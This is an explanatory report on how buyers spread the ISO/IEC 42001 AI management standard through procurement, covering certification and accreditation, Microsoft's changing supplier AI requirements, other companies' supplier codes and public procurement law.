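# How buyers spread ISO/IEC 42001 through procurement and supplier requirements

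## What is ISO/IEC 42001, and how can a buyer make a supplier adopt it?

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages the artificial intelligence (AI) it builds, supplies or uses. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. An organisation that follows the standard can hire an outside auditor to confirm this, and it receives a certificate if it passes. No general law requires the certificate, but customers can press suppliers to get one. A company or government department may refuse to buy AI from a supplier without the certificate, or may accept it as proof that the supplier meets the buyer's own rules. Microsoft, for example, applies such pressure through its supplier program.

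### What the standard requires

The standard sets requirements for an AI management system: the policies, roles, risk assessments, controls and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. It applies to organisations of any size, including those that only use AI made by others. National bodies republish the text without changing it, so the requirements are the same whichever edition a tender names. India's edition is the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), and SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards body, has issued the European edition.

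The core requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Clause 4 requires an organisation to determine its role (developing, providing or using AI systems), identify who has a stake in its AI and what they require, and set the scope of the management system. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning roles. Clause 6 contains most of the AI-specific work. The organisation decides which risks it will accept, sets up a repeatable risk assessment and plans how to treat the risks it finds. It also assesses how each system could affect individuals and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. Clause 7 covers resources, competence and records. Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans and repeat its assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes. Clauses 9 and 10 require internal audits, a review by top management, and action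 to correct failures and deal with their causes.

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups. They include recording where data came from, keeping event logs at least while a system is in use, and planning how to tell users about incidents. An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 and can design its own, but it must write a *statement of applicability* that lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it included and left out. Two certified firms can therefore have quite different controls, and a buyer would need to see each firm's statement to compare them.

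The standard sets requirements for how an organisation governs AI, not for how well or how safely a given system performs. ISO (2023) describes it as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". For example, the control on testing requires the organisation to define its own tests and its own criteria for using them, but the standard contains no accuracy score or error rate. A firm that sets a lenient threshold for its recruitment software, documents it and tests against it can therefore satisfy that control, even if a competitor with more accurate software fails it for having no test plan.

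A reasonable argument for working this way is that AI systems keep changing after release, because providers update the models and customers change the data and instructions around them, as Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAAF*, a review of accountability for applications of large language models. A test result can go out of date within weeks, but a firm with working procedures should notice the change and test again. A buyer who wants to know how a product performs today still has to find out by other means.

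### How certification works

A certification body is an outside firm that audits organisations against a standard and issues certificates. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for bodies that certify management systems of any kind, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI. NABCB, India's accreditation board, examines certification bodies using the checklist in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which covers both standards.

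The applicant first proposes a scope, which is the set of products, sites and activities that the certificate will cover. It can be a whole company or one part of it. The certification body must check that the scope includes all the significant processes and risks of the AI concerned, which limits how far an applicant can exclude difficult parts. Even so, a certificate that covers a company's customer-service chatbot gives very little assurance to a buyer of the same company's credit-scoring tool.

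The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documentation and judge whether the applicant is ready. In stage 2, they check whether the management system works in practice and whether the applicant follows its own policies. They interview staff, watch processes and read records. Because they check only a sample, they must tell the client that some uncertainty remains. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to certify. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary by an American accreditation body, the applicant must correct any major failure to meet the standard before it can be certified, but needs only a plan for correcting minor ones. If the certification body cannot verify the major corrections within six months of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

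The certificate normally lasts three years from the certification decision. Auditors return for a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, the first within 12 months of that decision, and carry out a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. Between visits, the holder must report major changes to its management system without delay. These audits do not check whether the holder complies with the law.

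The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so a buyer who obtains the statement can check that it is the right version. It must also carry a notice that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. The holder may not put the certification mark on a product or suggest that the certificate covers anything outside its scope. An advertisement for an "ISO 42001-certified chatbot" would break these rules.

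### Who checks the auditors

A firm can sell ISO/IEC 42001 audits without accreditation, which is official recognition that a certification body is competent to certify to a given standard. Accreditation usually comes from a national body such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). In *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, Sartoretto (2025) reports that Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, the first certification body that Canada accredited for this standard, warned against cheap certificates from unaccredited firms. Costa has an interest in the warning because MHM Advisory competes with those firms, but it is true that nobody has independently checked their competence and impartiality.

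Accreditation also helps a certificate gain recognition in other countries. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over the work of two older international bodies (IAF, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations*, 2026). It runs an international recognition arrangement for accredited certification, so that a buyer in one country can rely on an audit by a body accredited in another (Global ACI, 2026).

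Certification bodies began issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before the specialised rules for auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, were final. BSI, the British standards and certification company, issued its first certificate under the standard to KPMG Australia in November 2024 and announced its accreditation by the Dutch accreditation body in December (BSI, 2024). Canada accredited MHM Advisory against a draft of ISO/IEC 42006, and the final text appeared in July 2025. UKAS also granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to BSI, which announced it in November 2025 (BSI, 2025). During its pilot, UKAS had seven certification bodies close to completion and twelve more in progress. A buyer reviewing an early certificate therefore has some reason to ask who issued it and under which rules.

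ISO/IEC 42006, as ISO (2025) published it, tightens those rules in several places:

- A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits.
- Each auditor needs at least four years of work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training, besides recent auditing experience.
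- The certification body may not outsource the work, and it must follow set rules when it calculates how long an audit takes.
- Before the audit it must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If it cannot audit properly without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access.

The experience rule has an exception through 2027: an auditor can qualify to lead a team by having taken part in three audits against ISO/IEC 27001, the older information-security standard, instead of three AI audits. Some lead auditors will therefore have gained their qualifying experience in information security.

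### Why buyers ask, and how hard they press

A buyer can try out an AI product before paying for it, but cannot easily see how the supplier chose its training data, who approved the release or what happens after a complaint. If the buyer asks, it depends on the supplier's own account. If it sends its own auditors, the cost grows with every supplier. A certificate lets the buyer rely instead on an outside auditor, who has looked at records that the buyer will probably never see. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* describes accredited certification as a way to show customers that a competent and impartial body has assessed the supplier.

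Certification could also reduce paperwork. A software firm with 200 business customers may face 200 questionnaires about its AI, many with overlapping questions. One audit could cover the shared questions for all of them, but only if buyers accept the certificate in place of the questionnaire. A buyer who asks for both adds to the supplier's costs.

Buyers' demands vary widely in strength, and claims that customers "require" ISO/IEC 42001 often hide the differences. This table uses invented wordings to show four distinct cases.

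| Strength of demand | Typical wording | Position of a supplier with no certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory certificate | "The supplier must hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification." | Cannot win the contract |
| Accepted proof | "Show compliance with a certificate or an independent assessment." | Can qualify by the other route |
| Scored advantage | "Certification earns up to 5 points out of 100." | Can still win on price or quality |
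| Question on a form | "Do you hold ISO/IEC 42001? If not, describe your AI governance." | Answers no and explains |

A supplier has to get certified only if the buyer makes the certificate mandatory and the supplier needs the contract. In much public procurement, a buyer who names a standard must also accept equivalent proof, so many certificates that appear mandatory are only one accepted form of proof. Where other proof is accepted, the certificate competes with it on cost and convenience, and becomes more attractive as more buyers accept it. Five points for certification in a tender may decide the contract, but only if the bids are close. A question on a form is the weakest of the four demands, although suppliers often cannot tell how much the answer counts.

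A buyer that asks only for "ISO/IEC 42001 certification" may receive an unaccredited certificate whose scope doesn't include the product it is buying. To avoid this, the buyer has to specify accredited certification with a scope that covers the product.

Suppliers and buyers also speak of being "aligned" with the standard, which is a much weaker claim than being certified. A certified organisation has passed an outside audit for a stated scope, while "aligned" is a self-description with no fixed meaning. An organisation that calls itself aligned may have built the entire management system but not paid for the audit, or it may only have adapted a policy template. A contract that asks for alignment does not create demand for certificates, but it can still have force because the supplier might have to answer for its promise.

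### What happens further down the chain

The text of ISO/IEC 42001 does not support reading it as a requirement that certified firms demand certificates from their own suppliers. Such a requirement would spread one large buyer's demand down the supply chain without further effort, because most firms that sell AI products buy some of the AI from someone else.

Annex A.10 contains three controls on outside parties. A.10.2 requires the organisation to divide responsibilities for an AI system among itself, its partners, suppliers and customers. A.10.3 requires a process to ensure that what it uses from suppliers fits its own approach to responsible AI. A.10.4 requires it to consider its customers' expectations, which, under the accompanying guidance, can include contract terms. None of the three controls mentions a supplier's certificate. Under the guidance on A.10.3, the organisation should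 base its choice of suppliers, its requirements for them and its monitoring on what each one provides and the risk involved. It should also obtain adequate documentation and require the supplier to take corrective action if a component does not perform as intended.

A certified firm could try to justify leaving A.10.3 out of its statement of applicability, but it would still have to manage its suppliers. Clause 8.1, which is not optional, requires the firm to control outside products and services that matter to its management system. According to the NABCB checklist, auditors must also make sure that the firm's risk assessment covers its links to services outside the certified scope. The firm can demand a certificate from a supplier, or it can instead use contract terms, run its own tests or review the supplier's documents.

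Suppose an insurer buys claims-sorting software from a firm with 60 employees. The software runs on a large language model that the firm rents from a model provider. Chaturvedi and colleagues would call the three companies the deployer, the integrator and the provider. The insurer requires the software firm to hold an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers the claims software. The firm needs the contract, so it builds a management system and goes through the two-stage audit.

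To do this, the software firm has to deal with the model provider. It records what each of them is responsible for, assesses the risk that a model update will change how the software sorts claims, and asks for documentation of the model's limits. It may also try to negotiate advance notice of updates. If the provider holds a certificate, the firm can file it as evidence. If not, the firm can still pass its own audit by managing the risk in other ways, such as rerunning its tests after every update. The demand for a certificate therefore doesn't extend to the provider, though the firm does ask it for information.

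The insurer could extend the requirement with a flow-down clause, which obliges a supplier to impose the same requirement on its own subcontractors. The software firm would then have to obtain a certificate from its model provider, switch to a certified one, or lose the contract. A 60-person firm that rents a model on standard terms has little power to make the provider get certified, so the clause would mostly affect which provider it chooses. A certified provider has the same duties towards the companies that supply its data and computing, and it too can meet them without asking for certificates.

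## What does Microsoft require of its AI suppliers?

Microsoft requires every supplier that provides it with AI systems to show outside proof that the supplier follows Microsoft's rules for AI. The supplier can either hire an assessor to check it against those rules or submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Suppliers have had this choice since March 2026. Before then, suppliers whose AI could seriously affect people, for example by scoring their credit, had to hold the certificate. Some sources still describe the older rule as current.

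### How Microsoft enforces its rules

Microsoft applies its supplier rules through its Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance (SSPA) program. According to Microsoft's *SSPA* page, the program covers suppliers worldwide that handle personal data or confidential information for Microsoft, or that use AI systems in their work for it. The Supplier Data Protection Requirements (DPR) are a numbered list of these suppliers' duties, and a separate program guide sets out the proof each supplier must provide.

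Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) describes the current procedure. Each supplier fills in a data processing profile, selecting the kinds of work it wants to be eligible for. The profile covers, for example, whether the supplier will handle personal data, use subcontractors or provide AI systems, and each selection brings its own requirements. A supplier can avoid the AI requirements by leaving AI out of its profile, but Microsoft's business groups then cannot hire it for AI work.

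Once a year, Microsoft sends the supplier the DPR items that match its profile. The supplier has 90 days to declare that it complies with each item, a process Microsoft calls self-attestation. The SSPA team cannot extend this deadline. The supplier can answer that an item does not apply or conflicts with local law or its contract, but it has to explain why, and Microsoft's staff review the answer.

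A supplier that completes its tasks has Green status, and one that misses the deadline turns Red. Microsoft's purchasing tools check for Green status and the right approvals before allowing a purchase, so a Red supplier cannot receive new orders for work covered by the program. A new supplier cannot start work until it is Green. If a supplier changes its profile and leaves the resulting tasks unfinished after 90 days, Microsoft may deactivate its account in the accounts payable system.

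For riskier work, Microsoft also asks for independent assurance, which can be a certificate or a letter from an outside assessor confirming that the supplier complies. The supplier chooses and pays the assessor. Microsoft does not accept a letter that lists exceptions, so the supplier must correct every failure before submitting it.

The DPR overrides the supplier's contract unless a contract term expressly replaces a particular requirement (Microsoft, 2026, version 12). A large software company might be able to negotiate such a term, but a small contractor probably could not.

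### How the AI rules changed

Microsoft added AI requirements to the DPR in version 10, in autumn 2024. The new Section K had 18 items, numbered 53 to 70. Microsoft (2024) required suppliers to make someone responsible for each AI system, plan for incidents, document how well the system performs, and disclose which demographic groups might get worse service from it. Suppliers also had to carry out red teaming, in which testers probe a system for weaknesses, and fix the weaknesses before deployment.

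Version 10 also introduced the term Sensitive Use for AI whose foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential effect on a person's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights.

Section K did not mention ISO/IEC 42001. The evidence for a certificate rule under version 10 comes from Schellman, an audit firm, which reported in February 2025 that suppliers with sensitive uses would have to obtain the certificate and that other AI suppliers could choose to. Schellman has a commercial interest in the subject, as it describes itself in *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements* as both a preferred assessor for SSPA and an accredited certification body for ISO/IEC 42001. Its account is still credible because Microsoft published the same rule a few months later.

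Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (version 11, April 2025) required suppliers to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if their service involved a Sensitive Use. Microsoft's examples included credit scoring, university admissions, medical diagnosis and predictive maintenance of equipment. The AI rules applied only to publishers, which Microsoft described as suppliers that own, manage or control AI systems.

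Publishers of other AI could choose among several combinations of assessments and certificates. Those relying on certificates alone needed ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 27001 for information security and ISO 27701 for privacy. Those choosing an assessment against Section K had to use an assessor from Microsoft's preferred list.

In version 12, dated March 2026, Microsoft removed the special rule for Sensitive Use. All AI suppliers now choose between an independent assessment against Section K and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Microsoft also extended the requirement to deployers, suppliers that configure, host, integrate or run AI systems for it, regardless of who developed them. It also dropped the rule that only preferred assessors could examine Section K (Schellman, *Microsoft DPR v12*, 2026).

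| | Version 10 (autumn 2024) | Version 11 (April 2025) | Version 12 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in Section K | 18 | 18 | 13 |
| Certificate for Sensitive Use | Mandatory, according to Schellman | Mandatory | One of two options |
| Certificate for other AI | Optional | Optional, and not enough by itself | One of two options |
| Suppliers covered | Those providing services that involve AI | Publishers | Publishers and deployers |

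The claim that Microsoft requires ISO/IEC 42001 for sensitive AI therefore applies to versions 10 and 11. Drata, which sells compliance software, still had a help page about version 11 online in May 2026, and a reader could mistake the rule there for the current one. Microsoft's SSPA page showed version 12 in June 2026. Individual groups at Microsoft can still set extra requirements outside SSPA, so a contract might require the certificate even though the program does not.

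Microsoft gives no reason in the guide for ending the mandate. Schellman describes most of the revision as consolidation, and *Microsoft DPR Version 12 Updates* (Sefchick, 2026) describes Section K as more streamlined. Consolidation explains why Microsoft merged overlapping items, but not why a credit-scoring supplier no longer needs a certificate.

### Two suppliers under versions 11 and 12

Suppose a company has built a credit-scoring system that Microsoft uses to decide which consumers can pay for a device in instalments. The company runs the system as an online service on its own servers and processes applicants' personal data on Microsoft's instructions.

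Under version 11, the company had to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because credit scoring was a Sensitive Use. It also needed outside proof of its privacy and security practices because it handled personal data through an online service. ISO 27701 and ISO 27001 certificates would have met that requirement.

Under version 12, the privacy and security requirements are much the same, but the company can now have an assessor check it against Section K instead of getting certified. If the company already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, submitting that is easier than being assessed. If it has no AI management system, it would struggle to build one and pass a two-stage audit within 90 days, so it would probably choose the assessment, at least in the first year.

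Suppose a contractor takes a chatbot that another company developed, and configures and hosts it to answer Microsoft employees' questions about their benefits. Under version 11, the contractor could probably have left AI out of its profile, because Microsoft exempted suppliers that only used Microsoft Copilot or third-party AI that they did not publish. This was not certain, though, because a contractor that runs a chatbot arguably "manages" it, and the exemption did not apply if the AI came from the contractor's own subcontractor.

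Under version 12, the contractor is clearly a deployer. Microsoft requires the contractor itself to declare that it complies with Section K and to obtain either an assessment or a certificate. Nothing in the guide suggests that the chatbot developer's certificate would satisfy this requirement.

The contractor would also need information from the developer. Section K calls for disclosures about the model's design, training data and error rates, and a company that only hosts the chatbot may know none of these. The contractor could ask for this information in its contract with the developer, which does not need its own certificate under Section K.

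Version 12 is less clear about suppliers that only use AI as a tool. For example, a translation agency that drafts text with a chatbot falls under SSPA because it uses AI in its work for Microsoft. But it meets neither the publisher nor the deployer definition, because it does not provide an AI system to Microsoft or run one for Microsoft's users. Version 12 omits the sentence in version 11 that exempted such suppliers.

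### What Section K now covers

Section K has shrunk from 18 items to 13, numbered 51 to 63. Microsoft merged several of the old items and moved the one on training to another part of the DPR. It also added a ban on prohibited AI practices and removed three items altogether:

- **Red teaming.** Suppliers no longer have to show that testers have probed the system and that they have fixed the weaknesses found.
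- **Demographic groups.** Suppliers no longer have to identify groups that may get worse service, or explain differences in performance between them.
- **A separate item on a responsible AI program.** Microsoft still lists documents describing such a program as evidence for the item on accountability, so this change may make little practical difference.

The first two removals reduce what a supplier has to prove. Both requirements were still in version 11 (Microsoft, 2025). Under version 12, a supplier must still document its protections against known attacks, such as "jailbreaks" that get a model to ignore its restrictions, but it does not have to show that anyone has tried to break those protections. Microsoft also deleted the references to hallucinations and to unequal effects on demographic groups from the evidence for the risk assessment.

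After the edits, the DPR's definitions and requirements don't fully match. The DPR still defines red teaming, although no item in Section K requires it. The item on incidents still refers to a system's sensitive uses, a term Microsoft has removed from the list of key definitions.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may leave unchecked

Microsoft accepts the certificate in place of an assessment because it considers the standard a close match for Section K. This is reasonable for general governance, but the match is weaker where Microsoft's requirements are specific to its own contracts or to a particular product.

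| Section K items in version 12 | How far an ISO/IEC 42001 audit covers them |
|---|---|
| Contracts with AI suppliers, accountability and risk assessment (55–57) | Largely: the standard has its own requirements on all three |
| Monitoring and system health (59, 62) | Largely, if the supplier has adopted the relevant controls |
| Transparency and disclosures for each intended use (54, 58, 60) | Partly: the audit covers documentation and information for users, but not Microsoft's detailed list |
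| Incident plan and notice to Microsoft (53) | Partly: the audit covers planning for incidents, but not necessarily Microsoft's deadlines |
| Telling Microsoft about changes and withdrawing unsuitable uses (61, 63) | Partly: the audit covers how the supplier handles changes and failures |
| Microsoft's contract terms and prohibited practices (51, 52) | Little |

The item on prohibited practices forbids a supplier to design, develop, sell or use AI for these practices in its work for Microsoft. Its wording resembles the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI. A certified supplier would probably notice that a product was close to a banned use when it assessed the product's effects on people. But ISO auditors do not check legal compliance, and they work from samples, so they might never examine that product.

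Microsoft's incident requirements are also more specific than the standard's. A supplier that discovers a data incident, or a failure that could harm an intended use, must notify Microsoft by the earliest of three deadlines: the contract's, privacy law's, or "without undue delay". Its incident plan must state how long it would take to restore an earlier version of the whole system or switch off a single feature. The standard's control on incidents calls for a plan to inform users but sets no such deadlines. An ISO auditor could check Microsoft's terms among the customer requirements the supplier has identified, but a general audit may not examine one customer's contract.

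The largest difference is probably in item 60, on disclosures. For each intended use, the supplier must set acceptable error ranges, including rates of false positives and false negatives. The credit-scoring company, for instance, would have to state how often the system may rate a reliable borrower as a bad risk. An ISO audit could leave that figure out, because the standard lets the company define its own tests. The supplier must also describe the system's limitations and provide evidence of its accuracy, including how far the results apply to other uses.

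A supplier that submits a certificate must still declare that it complies with all 13 items, and Microsoft can ask to see the evidence. Under version 12, failing to provide it can change the supplier's status to Red. The certificate therefore replaces only the outside check on Section K. For items that an ISO audit does not cover, Microsoft relies on the supplier's declaration unless it asks for evidence.

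An assessor would have to address each of these items in Section K. Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026) has a row for each one, where the assessor records the supplier's answer and whether the evidence supports it. But the assessor only checks that the supplier's declaration is accurate, and much of the evidence is the supplier's own documents. Microsoft asks for assessors with "sufficient technical training and subject knowledge", but they can qualify through a certification from a privacy or security organisation. ISO/IEC 42006 sets stricter requirements for auditors' AI experience.

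The assessment is the better check on what a supplier has promised Microsoft, while an ISO audit examines more closely whether the supplier's governance works in practice. Neither includes an independent test of the AI system.

Microsoft's guide also does not require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to cover the service the supplier provides, or to come from an accredited body. By contrast, online software suppliers that submit an ISO 27001 certificate must have one that covers their service. Microsoft's reviewers may well reject an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the wrong product, but this is not in the published rules.

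### Does version 12 strengthen the pull towards the standard?

Publishers of sensitive AI now have less reason to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because Microsoft used to require it and now accepts other forms of proof. The alternative has also become easier. Section K is shorter, red teaming is no longer required, and suppliers can use assessors other than the ones Microsoft prefers. A company that sells its AI mainly to Microsoft has little reason to build a whole management system when it can pass an assessment of 13 items instead.

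Version 12 may lead more suppliers to seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Deployers now need outside proof for AI, and there could be many of them, since a company can install or run a model without developing one. The certificate is also more useful to suppliers whose other work needs only self-attestation. They can now avoid an assessment with ISO/IEC 42001 alone, whereas under version 11 they needed two further certificates.

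Suppliers with other customers have a further reason to prefer the certificate, because a bank or a hospital might also accept it, while a letter confirming compliance with Section K is written for Microsoft. Version 12 therefore puts less pressure on some suppliers but applies to more suppliers overall. Whether it leads to more certificates depends on how many deployers choose certification, and Microsoft's guide contains no figures on this. Firms that sell AI services to many large companies are the most likely to choose it, while small contractors that depend on Microsoft will probably take the assessment.

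## Which other companies and governments ask for the standard?

Documented demands for ISO/IEC 42001 are hard to find outside Microsoft. Brief searches of published supplier rules, some aimed at banks and telecoms companies, found no other company that names the standard in its own text. Similar searches for public tenders, mainly in the UK and India, found none that mention it. Other buyers may still ask for it, because many companies use private questionnaires and negotiated contracts with their suppliers. The searches did not cover healthcare companies, or tenders in the European Union, Australia, Singapore, the Gulf or US states.

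### What companies ask of AI suppliers instead

AT&T (2025), the American telecoms company, has a two-page list of AI requirements for its suppliers. Suppliers may use generative AI tools only if AT&T has approved them, and may not enter AT&T's information into outside tools unless their contract expressly allows it. They must review the tools' output for accuracy and possible bias, and tell AT&T where they have used it.

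AT&T assesses its suppliers' AI systems itself. Whenever a supplier introduces an AI system, gives it a new purpose or changes it significantly, the supplier must provide all the information AT&T's internal governance process requires. AT&T then assigns the system a risk level, and the supplier must cooperate in reducing the risks AT&T finds. The requirements don't mention any outside standard or exempt certified suppliers. A certified firm selling call-summary software to AT&T would go through the same process as an uncertified competitor, though it could probably complete the paperwork faster because it would already have records of its data sources and impact assessments.

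Law firms also publish rules of this kind. Addleshaw Goddard's *Procurement Policy and Supplier Code of Conduct* applies to every supplier of the London-based firm and lists 11 duties on AI. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be good evidence that a supplier meets some of them, such as having suitable governance and risk management, supervising outside AI providers and making sure staff understand AI. It would be weaker evidence for the duties that protect the firm's and its clients' data because, as with Microsoft's terms, an ISO audit may not examine one customer's contract. Under those duties, suppliers may not train AI on the data without written consent, must keep it in AI systems as briefly as possible, and must prevent people from seeing it through the use of those systems.

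Addleshaw Goddard does name standards in other parts of the same code. Suppliers must hold a certificate for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, or show that they are working towards one. They must also handle the firm's data in line with ISO 27001 "or equivalent". The firm doesn't explain why the AI section names no standard. One likely reason is that ISO/IEC 42001 is much newer, so few suppliers could have had a certificate when companies were first writing AI rules. Another is that the firm's most specific concerns are about confidentiality, which a contract can address more directly.

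Clifford Chance, another law firm, requires suppliers to have processes for using AI that are "aligned to good industry practice" and to the law. A supplier could cite ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of good practice, but this wording also lets it cite something else.

The standard could enter more supplier codes through the templates that buyers copy. In its guidance for AI customers, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards that independent assessments of AI providers should draw on. This is only advice, but buyers do use the group's material. Addleshaw Goddard, for example, ties its security requirements to one of the Alliance's questionnaires and to ISO 27001. A company that built its AI questionnaire in the same way might ask about ISO/IEC 42001 without having decided to favour it.

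### Why public buyers can rarely insist on a certificate

A private company can refuse to deal with uncertified suppliers, but public buyers have less freedom because procurement law is meant to keep contracts open to any supplier that can do the work. Laws differ on when a buyer must accept equivalent evidence in place of a certificate, and this affects how much pressure a tender can put on suppliers to get certified.

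The World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement covers larger contracts in its member countries, which include the United States, the EU states, the UK, Japan, Australia and Singapore, but not India. It requires buyers to base technical specifications on international standards where appropriate, which favours ISO/IEC 42001 over a purely national scheme. It also limits conditions of entry to those essential to ensure that a supplier can perform the contract, and bars specifications that create unnecessary obstacles to trade. Its wording on equivalents is fairly soft, since a buyer that describes a product by its design or characteristics should indicate only "where appropriate" that it will consider equivalent offers.

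EU Directive 2014/24 is stricter. A buyer that refers to a standard in its technical specifications must add the words "or equivalent". It cannot reject a bid for departing from the standard if the bidder proves, by any appropriate means, that its offer meets the requirements in an equivalent way.

The directive is less helpful to a bidder who follows the standard but has no certificate. A buyer may ask for a certificate from a particular kind of body as proof, and must accept certificates from equivalent bodies. It must accept other evidence, such as a technical file, only if the bidder, through no fault of its own, could not get a certificate in time. A firm that learned of the requirement three weeks before the deadline has a good case, and a better one than a firm that has sold AI to governments for years and decided not to pay for an audit.

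The directive has similar rules for certificates of quality assurance and environmental management. It does not mention AI management, so it is unclear whether a court would treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a form of quality assurance. Either way, the buyer's demands on bidders must be proportionate to the contract. A buyer could more easily show that requiring the certificate is proportionate for software that ranks benefit claimants than for a tool that transcribes meetings.

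The UK's Procurement Act 2023 lets a public buyer set conditions of participation, which a supplier must meet to win the contract. Each condition must be a proportionate way of ensuring that suppliers can perform the contract, and a buyer that requires particular qualifications must allow for their equivalents. The Act does not mention ISO/IEC 42001, but a certificate required as a condition of participation would most naturally count as a qualification.

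Buyers, including some outside these laws, already word their demands for older standards this way. UNOPS, the United Nations agency for project services, required bidders to hold either of two kinds of security certificate to enter a 2025 tender. The Pension Protection Fund (PPF), which protects members of failed British pension schemes, allows other certificates in a contract template, but the PPF decides which ones count.

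| Buyer | Standard named | What the buyer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Addleshaw Goddard | ISO 14001 (environment) | A certificate, or evidence of working towards one |
| Addleshaw Goddard | ISO 27001 (information security) | Following the standard or an equivalent, with yearly independent audits |
| UNOPS | ISO 27001 | A certificate, or a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the result of an American type of security audit |
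| PPF | ISO 27001 | A certificate, or an equivalent that the PPF approves |

Suppliers may find it harder to show equivalence for AI than for information security. SOC 2 is a well-known alternative to ISO 27001, so a buyer can name both and a supplier knows what to submit. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equally well-established alternative. A supplier might offer its own policies and audit records, or an independent assessor's report, and the buyer's staff would have to judge whether these are as good as a certificate. A cautious supplier may therefore get certified even though the law lets it submit other evidence.

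### How a certificate could enter a public tender

A British tender from October 2025 shows where a government buyer could ask for ISO/IEC 42001. The tender is for an AI tool to help planning officers decide planning applications, and the tool could eventually serve more than 300 local planning authorities. The buyer is the housing and local government ministry (MHCLG), and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is helping to run the process. DSIT and MHCLG's *Procurement Specific Questionnaire for AI-Augmented Planning Decisions Tender* (2025) estimates the value at £10 million over up to 39 months.

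The ministry first scores the suppliers' questionnaires and invites the top five to bid. Those five spend two unpaid weeks building a prototype, which they demonstrate live to the evaluators. To take part in the build, they need basic staff checks and Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed security certification. The winner must also follow the government's Technology Code of Practice. The tender's general instructions do not mention ISO/IEC 42001, but the appendix of mandatory and other requirements might.

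A buyer using this design could make "ISO/IEC 42001 certification or equivalent" a mandatory requirement, or award points for it when scoring the supplier's team and capability. It could also ask how the supplier manages risks from its AI and mention the certificate as one possible answer.

The timetable would make a mandatory requirement hard to meet. The ministry published the tender on 27 October and wanted the questionnaires back about a month later, with the contract due to start on 22 January. A supplier that began building a management system on the day of publication would have almost no chance of completing a two-stage audit before the questionnaire was due. The requirement would therefore favour firms that already had certificates and encourage others to get one before the next tender. If a bidder relied on a subcontractor's language model, the tender would also have to specify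 whether the certificate must cover the bidder's own work, the model or both.

The British government also buys AI through a standing list of approved suppliers. It has extended the list to February 2029 and raised its value to £400 million, according to a notice on Find a Tender, the government's tender site. The entry criteria are in a separate bid pack. In its description of the list for buyers, the Government Commercial Agency mentions compliance with the government's own Data Ethics Framework and AI Procurement Guidelines. Adding ISO/IEC 42001 to the entry criteria for a list like this would affect more suppliers than adding it to one tender, because every supplier would have to meet the criteria before competing for any of the work.

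### What official guidance on buying AI contains

The UK came closest to bringing the content of ISO/IEC 42001 into public procurement. In November 2024, DSIT published a draft self-assessment tool for businesses, *AI Management Essentials*, which drew on ISO/IEC 42001, the AI risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and the EU's AI Act. A company would answer multiple-choice questions on ten topics, such as whether it keeps a record of its AI systems and whether its risk assessments give consistent and comparable results. The company would not receive a certificate, and DSIT did not treat completing the tool as compliance with the standard.

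DSIT also asked the public about requiring companies that sell AI to the government to complete AIME and show that they had basic management processes in place. This would have spread some of the standard's practices to government suppliers without their needing an ISO audit.

After receiving 65 responses, DSIT decided not to publish AIME or require it in procurement, according to the *Government response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials* (2025). DSIT concluded that the tool was too broad to suit companies of every size and role, and now plans simpler guidance for small and medium-sized firms that deploy AI. Some respondents had asked for explicit links to legal standards and existing frameworks, but DSIT declined because these change quickly. Its future guidance may therefore not refer companies to ISO/IEC 42001.

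The UK government's policy note *PPN 017* suggests that public buyers consider requiring suppliers to declare when they are likely to use AI in delivering a service. Buyers can then ask for further details. A supplier can make this declaration without having any particular management system.

Australia's federal Digital Transformation Agency published model contract clauses for buying AI in March 2025. They cover both services in which the seller may use AI and AI systems built to order, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025), a bulletin from AGS, the government's legal service. In *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025) point out that the clauses are not mandatory, but these lawyers expect other customers to copy at least parts of them. A standard mentioned in optional clauses would bind a supplier only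 if the buyer put that wording into the contract.

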